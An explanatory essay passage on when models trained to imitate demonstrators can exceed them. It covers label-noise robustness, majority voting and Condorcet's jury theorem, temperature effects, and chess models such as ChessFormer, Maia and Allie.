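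*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Hinton co-wrote, describes an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of the digits 0 to 9. The researchers trained a small network on 50,000 of the images. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01 percent of new images. When they changed each training label, with a probability of 50 percent, to one of the nine wrong digits, it misread only 2.29 percent. When 80 percent of the labels were wrong, it misread 8.23 percent.

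The researchers changed the labels once, before training began, so the network never saw a mislabelled image with its correct label and had to learn from similar images. If 80 percent of the 7s have wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit accounts for about 9 percent of the labels on 7s, while the correct label accounts for 20 percent. A network that learns these shares and gives the most likely answer will be right. In chess and language too, the exact same situation seldom occurs twice, so an imitator has to average over similar ones.

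In general, if there are $K$ possible labels and a share $p$ of them are wrong, the correct label remains the most common as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For ten digits, the threshold is an error rate of 90 percent. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that below this threshold, certain kinds of network approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grows. Proposition 3 has the same threshold, expressed as $\rho < 1$. A demonstrator who picks at random from ten actions with probability $\rho$ is wrong in nine tenths of those cases, so the error rate is below 90 percent whenever $\rho$ is below 1.

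Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, came close to the threshold in practice. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, which left about 11 percent of the labels correct, and still got more than 90 percent accuracy on MNIST. Noisier data required more correct labels. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

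The network also has to average out the errors instead of memorising them. Large networks can fit every wrong label in their training data, and Kaplun, Malach and colleagues discuss cases in which such a network reproduces the noise on new examples. It then behaves like a copy of the demonstrator sampled at temperature 1, errors included, even though it gives only one answer per image. They show that these networks can still be good teachers for a second network trained on their outputs.

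Hinton compares the digit-reading network to a student who dismisses half of what an adviser says and ends up smarter than the adviser. But the network has less to go on than the student, who can check the adviser's claims against books and experiments. It has only the labels, and it can separate the good labels from the bad only because the bad ones are scattered. Guan and colleagues write that a network can outdo its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

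### Errors that do not average out

Rolnick and colleagues also tested what happens when the errors are less random. They made one wrong label more and more common while keeping 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The network performed well until that wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Its accuracy then fell as the wrong label became the most likely one.

Always taking the most likely action can make a copy worse than its demonstrator when the demonstrator's most common action is a mistake. Suppose a chess player misunderstands a certain kind of endgame and plays a losing move 60 percent of the time and the right move 40 percent of the time. At temperature 1, her copy also plays the right move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the losing move.

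The copy can still be better overall. Suppose she finds the best move 73 percent of the time in positions she understands, and her errors there are scattered, as in the earlier example. If she misunderstands 10 percent of positions, she finds the best move in about 70 percent of all positions, and her low-temperature copy finds it in 90 percent. She would have to misunderstand about 40 percent of positions before the copy lost its advantage. However, average accuracy can understate the damage if the positions she misunderstands are the ones that decide games.

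A model can't extract anything useful from a judge whose policy is worthless. Dawes recounts a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded numerical features, and rated each case's severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, models of these doctors did no better than the doctors. But a formula fitted to the actual survival times, using the features the doctors had recorded, did predict survival. The doctors had recorded useful features but weighed them wrongly, and the models of their ratings copied the wrong weights.

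Real experts make both random and consistent errors. Guan and colleagues report that doctors who graded the same photograph of an eye twice, some time apart, gave the same grade 70.7 percent of the time. If the random slips were spread evenly over the other four grades, a doctor would give his usual grade about 84 percent of the time, and a copy could remove the other 16 percent. But two different doctors agreed only 55.4 percent of the time. If all doctors had the same usual grade for each photograph and differed only by random slips, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. Some of them must therefore be consistently wrong about some photographs, and a copy of one such doctor would repeat those errors every time.

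## Combining many demonstrators by choosing the likeliest action

A model that imitates one doctor repeats that doctor's consistent errors, but other doctors may be wrong about different photographs. A model trained on many doctors' grades learns how often they give each grade to a photograph, and at a temperature near zero it chooses the most common grade. This amounts to a vote in which a doctor who always gives a photograph the same grade casts one full vote for it, and a doctor who wavers between two grades splits his vote in proportion to how often he gives each.

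Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two demonstrators who are each wrong more often than right. With invented numbers, and with the middle of three moves as the good one:

| | Left | Middle (good) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Second player | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Model of both, temperature 1 | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Model of both, temperature near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

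A low-temperature model trained on only one of the players would always play that player's most common bad move. One trained on both always plays the good move, because the players have that move in common but make different bad ones.

### When the vote beats the best voter

Write $\hat{f}_T$ for the imitator at temperature $T$, and $\hat{f}_{\max}$ for the imitator that always takes the likeliest action, choosing at random if several are tied. Proposition 2 of the paper states that

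$$R(\hat{f}_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some temperature $T$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$R(\hat{f}_{T'}) > \max_i R(f_i) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le T' \le T$$

The imitator outperforms its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature exactly when $\hat{f}_{\max}$, which gives the most common answers, does. As the temperature falls, the imitator's probabilities approach those of $\hat{f}_{\max}$. Average reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it approaches the reward of $\hat{f}_{\max}$ too. If that limit is above the best demonstrator's reward, the imitator must outperform the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold. The converse holds because a temperature of zero gives $\hat{f}_{\max}$ itself.

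Proposition 2 doesn't tell us whether the commonest answers are any good. Proposition 4 describes one case in which they are. Divide all questions into $k$ separate fields, one for each of $k$ specialists. Specialist $i$ always gives the best answer in field $i$ and guesses blindly among all $n$ possible answers everywhere else. If each question has one best answer, the average of the specialists' policies is

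$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{kn}, \qquad P(\text{each other answer}) = \frac{k-1}{kn}$$

The best answer leads by $1/k$ on every question, so $\hat{f}_{\max}$ is always right. The proposition implies that the imitator outperforms every specialist at low temperatures if the test includes questions from at least two fields. On a test from a single field, that field's specialist would already have a perfect score.

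Suppose there are ten specialists, ten possible answers to each question, and a test that covers the specialists' fields evenly. Each specialist scores 19 percent, by answering the tenth of the questions in their own field correctly and guessing the rest with a one-in-ten chance of being right. The imitator also scores 19 percent at temperature 1, but it scores 100 percent near temperature zero. It does so without information about who wrote each answer, even though the specialists answer questions outside their fields as often as questions within them. The result depends on the nine specialists who don't know an answer spreading their guesses evenly, which people rarely do.

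The paper's formula for temperature is not the usual one. Software normally applies a function called the *softmax* to the logarithms of the probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the probabilities themselves:

$$\text{usual: } \frac{e^{\log p(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{\log p(b)/T}} \qquad\qquad \text{paper: } \frac{e^{p(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{p(b)/T}}$$

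Their version changes the probabilities even at $T = 1$, where shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 43, 32 and 26. At $T = 0.1$ it gives the most likely move 95 percent, against 99.9 percent under the usual formula. Both versions put all the weight on the most likely output as the temperature falls towards zero, and the proofs of Propositions 2 and 4 use only that limit. The choice of formula therefore affects the temperature at which an imitator overtakes its demonstrators, but not whether it overtakes them.

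### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result about voting and truth in 1785. Suppose $n$ people vote on a question with two possible answers, where $n$ is odd. Each is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

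If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75 percent of the time with 11 voters, 93 percent with 51, and 98 percent with 101. These figures come from List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), which also extends the theorem to questions with more than two answers, where the right answer needs more votes than any other but not a majority. If each voter has a 35 percent chance of picking the right one of five answers, and chances of 20, 15, 15 and 15 percent of picking the wrong ones, the right answer comes first among 101 voters 97 percent of the time, even though nearly two thirds of voters are wrong.

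A low-temperature imitator follows the same rule. It chooses the right answer only if that answer is the most common, even if its share is small. With real data, an unlucky sample of voters can put a wrong answer ahead, especially when the margin is narrow. Unlimited data would remove this risk. List and Goodin calculate that when voters choose between two answers and are each right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 74 percent of the time.

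The theorem's weak point is its assumption that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots do not guarantee this, because voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose 70 percent of people are right on four fifths of the questions, but only 20 percent are right on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. People are then right 60 percent of the time on average. If many people vote between two answers, the majority is right on the first kind of question and wrong on the second, so it scores 80 percent, and adding voters cannot raise that.

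People also copy each other. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model a crowd in which a few members never change their answers and everyone else keeps adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member. If three of the fixed members are right and two are wrong, their formula gives the majority of an unlimited crowd a 69 percent chance of being right. That is better than the 60 percent chance from copying one fixed member at random, but far from certain. A billion web pages that repeat one another may likewise contain only a few independent opinions.

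### A test with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested the voting effect on text, using simulated experts whose errors were independent. They took the structure of a database of real-world facts and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that the model they trained could not have learned the facts beforehand. The resulting *knowledge graph*, a network of things linked by relations, had about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. One fact is that Glimmerhold's place of death is Galadron Abyss.

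Each expert received a personal version of the graph. Each fact in it was correct with a fixed probability, called the *coverage*; otherwise, another entity of the same type replaced one end of the link. An expert might believe that Glimmerhold died somewhere else, or that someone else died in Galadron Abyss. Each paragraph an expert wrote listed everything that expert believed about one entity. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs for each combination of coverage and number of experts, and tested it on completing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

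At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' coverage, as Proposition 1 predicts. At temperature 0, with 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, accuracy exceeded 80 percent. This is possible when the wrong answers are spread over many options. About 20 of the 100 experts know where Glimmerhold died. If the other 80 name places at random from a list of 400, most wrong places get no votes and hardly any gets more than two or three. With only five places to choose from, each wrong place would average 20 votes, and the right one would have no advantage.

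Each expert in this experiment repeats the same false belief in every paragraph, so lowering the temperature of a model trained on one expert could not correct that belief. The improvement must come from differences between experts. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation where five labellers, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule, sorted points into ten classes. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels outperformed the best labeller when the labellers differed enough and the temperature was low. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows how the people who wrote those models' training text would have scored.

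These simulations confirm that a neural network trained only to predict can carry out the vote. They don't show that human errors are scattered enough for the vote to work, because the researchers scattered the errors themselves. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that "nonexperts often share their misconceptions about a topic". Chess models trained on real players' games are a better test of whether human errors are scattered enough.

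### Shared misconceptions

Lowering the temperature makes the model worse when most demonstrators share a mistake, just as it does when a single chess player keeps repeating one. If 60 percent of people give the same wrong answer to a question and the rest give the right one, a person picked at random is right 40 percent of the time, but a model trained on their answers is almost always wrong at a temperature near zero.

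Real misconceptions of this size are easy to find. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. In another of their studies, art professionals judged the market prices of 90 twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional had reasonably allowed for the rarity of expensive works, and the vote counted that one consideration repeatedly, once for each member of the panel.

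Some people knew the right answer, but they were outvoted. Prelec and colleagues recovered some of this lost knowledge by also asking people to predict how others would answer, then choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted. People who knew that Harrisburg was the capital expected to be in the minority, while those who said Philadelphia expected nearly everyone to agree. Over 490 questions, this method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. A low-temperature imitator picks the most common answer without this correction.

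Better imitation does not help either. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that many people get wrong, introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. The paper argues that larger models should produce more of these falsehoods because they match the training text more closely.

A few shared misconceptions can be enough to prevent transcendence. If most people have misconceptions about a tenth of the questions on a test, and the low-temperature model gets all the others right, it scores 90 percent. That is lower than the score of a single demonstrator who has none of those misconceptions and gets 95 percent.

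The lowest temperature isn't always the best, either. Suppose a test has two questions with two possible answers each, and every demonstrator is right 60 percent of the time on the first and 49 percent on the second. They average 54.5 percent. An imitator at temperature 0.5 averages 58.6 percent, because it gains much more on the first question than it loses on the second. As the temperature approaches zero, its average falls to 50 percent, because it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. Proposition 2 does not cover this case, in which the imitator transcends its demonstrators at a moderate temperature but not at a very low one.

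### Rare insights

A vote also discards good ideas that few people have. In some chess position, 5 percent of players might find a brilliant sacrifice, while 70 percent make one solid move and 25 percent make another. The model plays the sacrifice 5 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 0.5 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches 0. If one in twenty players in the training data is a master, the model at low temperature will follow the other nineteen wherever they agree with each other and disagree with the master.

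The sacrifice loses the vote because the other players agree on another move, not because it is rare. If the other 95 percent had split evenly among thirty moves, each would have about 3 percent, and the low-temperature model would play the sacrifice every time. Voting therefore preserves rare knowledge when everyone else is guessing, as in Proposition 4, but not when they share a reasonable second-best answer.

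*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can miss answers that some voters get right, though it tested 15 language models rather than people. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, while at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

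Even a successful vote only picks the answer that the demonstrators already give most often. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Likely words and likely answers

So far each response has been a single choice, such as a move or a name. A language model writes a long answer one token at a time, and temperature acts on each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying temperature this way is not the same as favouring the most likely complete text, although people often assume it is.

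An example adapted from theirs shows why. Of 100 people solving a problem, 40 begin with algebra and all write the same solution. The other 60 begin with a diagram, after which 30 write one solution and 30 write another. The algebraic solution is the commonest, at 40 percent. But a model at a temperature near zero begins with the diagram, because 60 is more than 40, and never writes the algebraic solution at all. At temperature 0.5 the weights of the two openings are

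$$\text{diagram: } (0.3+0.3)^2 = 0.36, \qquad \text{algebra: } 0.4^2 = 0.16$$

so the algebraic solution's share falls from 40 percent to 31. Squaring the probability of each complete solution instead would give the diagram $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$ and raise the algebraic solution's share to 47 percent. Token by token, the model holds a series of votes, and only people who would have written the text so far take part in the next one. The 40 who prefer algebra have no influence after the first step. Propositions 2 and 4 treat the whole response as one choice, so they do not guarantee that choosing likely tokens will produce the likeliest long proof or essay.

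The most likely text also doesn't always contain the most likely answer. Suppose 30 percent of people write the same wrong solution, while 70 percent reach the right answer by four different routes, each used by 17.5 percent. The most common text is then wrong, even though the most common answer is right. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this problem in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Favouring likely complete texts before voting on the final answers made the vote less accurate in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

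A more direct way to find the most likely answer is to have the model write many solutions and choose the most common final answer, a method called *self-consistency*. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, applied it to three reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 solutions to each question. The most common answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in 43 percent of cases but had fewer votes. In the other 57 percent, no solution reached the right answer, so no way of counting votes could have found it.

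## Chess models trained only on human games

Voting among demonstrators works only if their mistakes differ. Chess is a good test of whether they do, because a huge number of games by players of known strength are on record, and a program that imitates those players can play and be rated on the same scale.

### How ratings work

A chess rating predicts results. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is about

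$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 500-point lead gives 0.95. Human skill varies so widely that some Lichess players are 2,600 points apart, as *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) notes.

Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of game, including *bullet* (one minute per player), *blitz* (three to eight minutes), *rapid* (eight to fifteen) and *classical* (longer). A 1500 rating at one speed isn't quite equivalent to 1500 at another.

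### ChessFormer

To test their theory of transcendence, Zhang and colleagues trained three models called ChessFormer. Each is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million *parameters*, or adjustable numbers. The training games came from a Lichess database of about a billion games played between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, a second on games up to 1300 and the third on games up to 1500.

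The models read and write chess as text, one character at a time, in standard notation, where "Nf3" means a knight moves to the square f3. Their input doesn't include a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The result of each game comes at the end of its text, so a model learns to predict who won, but the training doesn't favour the winner's moves over the loser's.

To get opponents of known strength, the researchers had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia bots at three of its weaker levels. These levels earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

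At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper also gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Luck cannot explain the two successes. By the rating formula, a 1500-rated player should score about 57 points in those 300 games, a 1300-rated player about 24 and a 1000-rated player about 5. ChessFormer 1000 should win at least nine games in ten against the best players it learned from. Its performance therefore refutes Verma's version of the ceiling claim, but not Silver and Sutton's doubts about superhuman ability, because a 1500 rating is slightly below the Lichess average.

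### Where the extra strength comes from

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
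|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain from lowering the temperature was 2.15 percentage points per move, and the model made about 38 moves per game. A few positions accounted for much of the gain, some with improvements of more than five points. In one of the paper's examples, Black's rook is pinned against the queen and every move but one loses a lot of material. At temperature 1 the model spreads its choices over several moves, and as the temperature falls it settles on the one that avoids this loss. This fits the common view that weak players play reasonable moves for most of the game and then blunder at a critical moment.

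Lowering the temperature also removes the model's own mistakes, such as odd moves to which an imperfectly trained network gives a small probability. Some of the 2.15 points may come from that. But removing these mistakes could at most make the model a better copy of its demonstrators, so it cannot explain a rating hundreds of points above the best of them.

The vote is also less literal than in the theory, because after about move 15 most games reach a position that nobody in the record has faced. The network then has to combine the moves that players chose in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal activity and found that it distinguished positions by who was winning, which suggests that it groups them in a useful way.

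ChessFormer 1000 gets its strength by reliably choosing moves that weak players find fairly often, so Zhang and colleagues claim only "denoising of errors", not "novel abstract reasoning".

### Why the third model fell short

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its demonstrators' moves were less varied. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in this way. Players rated 1500 would then share more of their errors, so voting would remove fewer of them.

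They measured variety with *normalised entropy*. If players choose move $a$ in a position with probability $p(a)$, and there are $n$ legal moves, it is

$$H = \frac{-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)}{\log_2 n}$$

This measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose evenly among all the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves and players split 60, 30 and 10 percent among three of them, it is 0.26. The researchers averaged it over roughly 3,000 common positions for each cap, and the average fell as the cap rose.

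This is weak support for their explanation. Only positions with more than 100 recorded moves were included, which leaves out most of the middlegame. Stronger players would also agree more often simply because more of them find the good move. And entropy does not depend on which move is popular, so shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent give the same figure whether the most popular move is the best one or a blunder.

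A limit in the models could also explain the result. All three have the same size and handicaps. If those handicaps keep any ChessFormer from playing much above 1500, the first two models would end up near 1500 and the third would not pass it, which is what happened.

The models may be handicapped by the rule that a model loses if all five of its tries at a move are illegal. Near temperature zero, the five tries are almost always the same, so a model loses the game if its most probable move is illegal in even one position. If that happened in one position out of 200, the model would lose about 17 percent of its 38-move games this way.

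ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, so it can miss the most common move, just as a language model can miss the most common solution. If 45 percent of players would push a certain pawn and the other 55 percent would move a knight, divided about evenly among three squares, the pawn push is the most common move. At low temperature, ChessFormer never plays it, because "N" for knight is the most likely first character.

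A network given only the list of moves must also use some of its capacity to work out where the pieces are. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated project with nearly the same name, describes Maia-3, the newest Maia model, which takes the board position as input. A version with 5 million parameters predicted human moves 55.4 percent of the time. Allie, which has 355 million parameters and is given only the list of moves, predicted them 55.7 percent of the time.

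A model that sees only the moves, not the board, can still learn to play legally. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that Allie's top-ranked move was legal in essentially every position from human games and in 99.9 percent of positions from random games. Allie is seven times the size of ChessFormer and treats each move as a single unit. Training a model like Allie or Maia-3 on the same games, with player ratings capped at 1500, would show whether ChessFormer was limited by the players it learned from or by its network.

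### What a rating cap measures

The cap is a demanding standard in one respect, because it is the rating of the best demonstrators, and most were weaker. But a rating measures how people play under a clock. Someone rated 1000 may blunder with ten seconds left in a position where she would find the right move if she had a minute. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded bullet games from Maia's data because players in them often care more about the clock than about good moves. ChessFormer doesn't play under time pressure, and it may outperform its demonstrators partly by avoiding mistakes they made in a hurry. It plays better than they did in the recorded games, which is what transcendence requires, but not necessarily better than they could with more time to think.

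The test also measured ChessFormer's strength indirectly. The Maia bots got their ratings from games against people, Stockfish from games against the bots, and ChessFormer from games against Stockfish. A deliberately weakened engine makes different kinds of mistakes from a person, so a program could do better or worse against it than against people of the same rating. An error of 50 or 100 points from this source would hardly affect the result for ChessFormer 1000, which exceeded its cap by about 450 points or more, but it could matter for ChessFormer 1500.

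Cheating is a less serious worry at these ratings. If some players secretly used engines, a model trained on their games might be learning from the engines. Carlson (2026) found in *Matilda* that openly labelled engine accounts and accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76 to 98 percent of the unfiltered data on players rated above 3000, but that the club-level data was essentially clean.

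### The Maia bots

Maia provides a partly independent check on ChessFormer. It avoids ChessFormer's two main handicaps because it takes the board position as input and chooses among whole moves. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that helped develop Maia, trained each of its nine versions on games by players within a 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Three of the versions play on Lichess as bots.

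Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, write that every version plays above the band it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The rapid ratings on the Lichess pages of Maia 1100, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 agree with this for the first two bots but not for the third:

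| Bot | Training band | Rapid rating | Difference from middle of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1510 | +360 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | about 1700 | +150 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | about 1755 | −195 |

Ratings at other speeds follow the same pattern. In blitz, Lichess has rated Maia 1100 at 1459 and Maia 1900 at 1686. Chessbenchllm's leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which uses the bots as fixed reference points, puts them at 1628 and 1816 in classical.

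Maia 1500 casts some doubt on the explanation that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training data lacked variety. Maia 1500 learned only from players in one narrow rating band, while ChessFormer 1500 also learned from much weaker players, yet Maia 1500 plays about 100 points above the top of its band. The comparison is imperfect because the two models' ratings come from different kinds of opponents, but it suggests that players at the 1500 level make different enough mistakes for voting to help, and that ChessFormer's own limits at least partly caused its failure.

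The advantage over the demonstrators disappears with Maia 1900, which was trained on stronger players. Two opposing effects could explain this. Choosing the most likely move removes some of the demonstrators' mistakes, while imperfect copying adds new ones. Weak players make many scattered mistakes, and their reasons for a move are often simple enough for a network to learn. Strong players make fewer mistakes to remove, and their moves are harder to predict without looking ahead.

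A test by the Lichess blogger jk_182, described in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, fits this account. jk_182 gave three versions of Maia 20,552 chess puzzles, each a position in which the solver must find a winning sequence of moves. Judged on complete solutions, Maia 1100 performed at a puzzle rating of 1336, Maia 1500 at 1362 and Maia 1900 at 1363, so learning from players 800 points stronger barely improved Maia's tactics. In most positions the three versions chose the same move, whether right or wrong.

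The bots' ratings are also imperfect measures of strength. People choose whether to play a bot, and a bot that usually gives the same reply to the same position can lose to the same trick many times. This could lower its rating and might explain part of Maia 1900's shortfall.

### Copying strong players

Allie gives a fuller picture of what happens at higher ratings. Its designers trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022, chosen so that every 100-point band of skill had roughly equal weight. The text of each game began with the two players' ratings, so a user can tell Allie to play like someone rated 1100 or 2500. The designers then had several versions play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess, and worked out how strong each version appeared to be from its scores:

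| System | Apparent rating against 1100-rated players | Apparent rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie at temperature 1, set to opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie playing its likeliest move, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia version closest to opponent's level | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search in harder positions | 1196 | 2528 |

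Against weak players, Allie at temperature 1 is almost exactly as strong as the people it imitates, as Proposition 1 predicts for a faithful copy. Against 2500-rated players, it plays about 360 rating points below the level it was set to. Always playing the most likely move, instead of sampling, reduces this gap by about 120 points, but even then Allie lost three quarters of its games against players rated above 2400.

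These ratings are rough. The likeliest-move version plays the same way against everyone, so it should have one rating, yet its two figures differ by 461 points. When one side wins nearly every game, the estimate depends on a few upsets. Maia's rating of 2138 against 2500-rated players is also hard to reconcile with Maia 1900's much lower rating on Lichess. If 2138 is more accurate, Maia 1900 plays above its rating band.

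The study also did not repeat ChessFormer's experiment, because no version of Allie combined a low skill setting with a low temperature. The 1799 result is therefore not evidence of whether Allie can outplay 1100-rated demonstrators by averaging their moves. Tests of the newer Maia models do not settle the question either, because they measure move prediction rather than playing strength. Tang and colleagues evaluated Maia-2 on how accurately it predicts moves and how smoothly its predictions change with skill, and Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1 percent of human moves.

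Strong players are probably hard to copy because they check several lines before choosing a move, while a network like Allie's or Maia's proposes one without working through what might follow. Carlson tested this by training pairs of otherwise identical models to predict human moves and giving one model in each pair Stockfish's scores for the candidate moves. The scores reduced the prediction loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for players above 3000. In Go, search results helped to predict professionals' moves but made almost no difference for amateurs. The benefit was as large for professional games from 2014 and 2015 as for games from 2025, so it doesn't come from modern players memorising engine moves.

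Allie is thus weak at the highest ratings because it fails to copy strong players well. Its results don't show how well a network would play if it could copy a 2500-rated player accurately and then avoid that player's occasional mistakes.

### Learning from engines and adding search

Some well-known chess programs trained by imitation learned from non-human demonstrators. Google DeepMind built a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, training it on Stockfish's estimates of who is winning in each position. The model predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. A model trained this way can beat most people and still be weaker than Stockfish, so its strength against people does not show that imitation can exceed the demonstrator.

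Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for Maia-3, which learned from people, and Leela-CF, which learned from games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself with search. Leela-CF reached a rating of 2374 by playing the move it ranked highest, without searching, and finished 75 points above the largest DeepMind model in the same tournament. A network can therefore play strong chess without search if its demonstrator is strong enough. These ratings come from an engine tournament, so they are not directly comparable with the Lichess ratings for Maia and Allie.

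The last two rows of the Allie table are a different case because the program, though trained only on human games, did more than copy them. Allie predicts how likely each move is, who will win, and how long a person would think. It learned to predict the winner from the results of the recorded games. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses the first two predictions to explore possible continuations, focusing on moves that are likely or promising. The stronger version explores 50 continuations per move on average, and more when Allie predicts that a person would think longer.

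Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe what this search approaches, given enough time, as the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted result of playing move $a$ in position $s$, $p$ is the set of move probabilities learned from people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $p$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure counts. A very large $\lambda$ makes the program imitate people, and a smaller one shifts it towards the moves with the best predicted results.

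The Allie paper says that the model learned "exclusively from humans". This is true of its data, but its search also scores how well each move works, which imitation learning does not do. The search uses the outcomes of games to choose better moves than the recorded players would have made. The improvement from 2136 to 2528 against the strongest opponents is therefore evidence for combining imitation with search. Even with search, Allie did not clearly surpass its best demonstrators, since it played about as well as its 2500-rated opponents and had learned from the games of players at that level.

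## Combining knowledge that no single demonstrator has

A model that copies chess players gains mainly by removing their mistakes, because they all play the same game. Writers differ more in what they know. Lawyers write most of the text about contracts and chemists write most of the text about solvents, so a model that predicts both will tend to answer legal questions like a lawyer and chemical questions like a chemist. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. It doesn't require voting or changing the sampling temperature. The model also doesn't need to identify the author, because the question indicates who is likely to be answering.

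### Writing about what one knows

Take two experts, $a$ and $b$. For a given question, let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the shares of the recorded answers that come from each, and let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the average rewards of their answers. At temperature 1 the imitator earns $g_a r_a + g_b r_b$. Because the shares add up to one, this equals

$$\frac{r_a + r_b}{2} + \frac{(g_a - g_b)(r_a - r_b)}{2}$$

Averaged over a test, the first term is the midpoint between the two experts' scores. An imitator that beats both experts must also beat the midpoint, so the second term must be positive on average:

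$$E\left[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\right] > 0$$

This is Theorem 2.1 of the paper. Broadly, each expert has to supply more of the answers to the questions they answer better.

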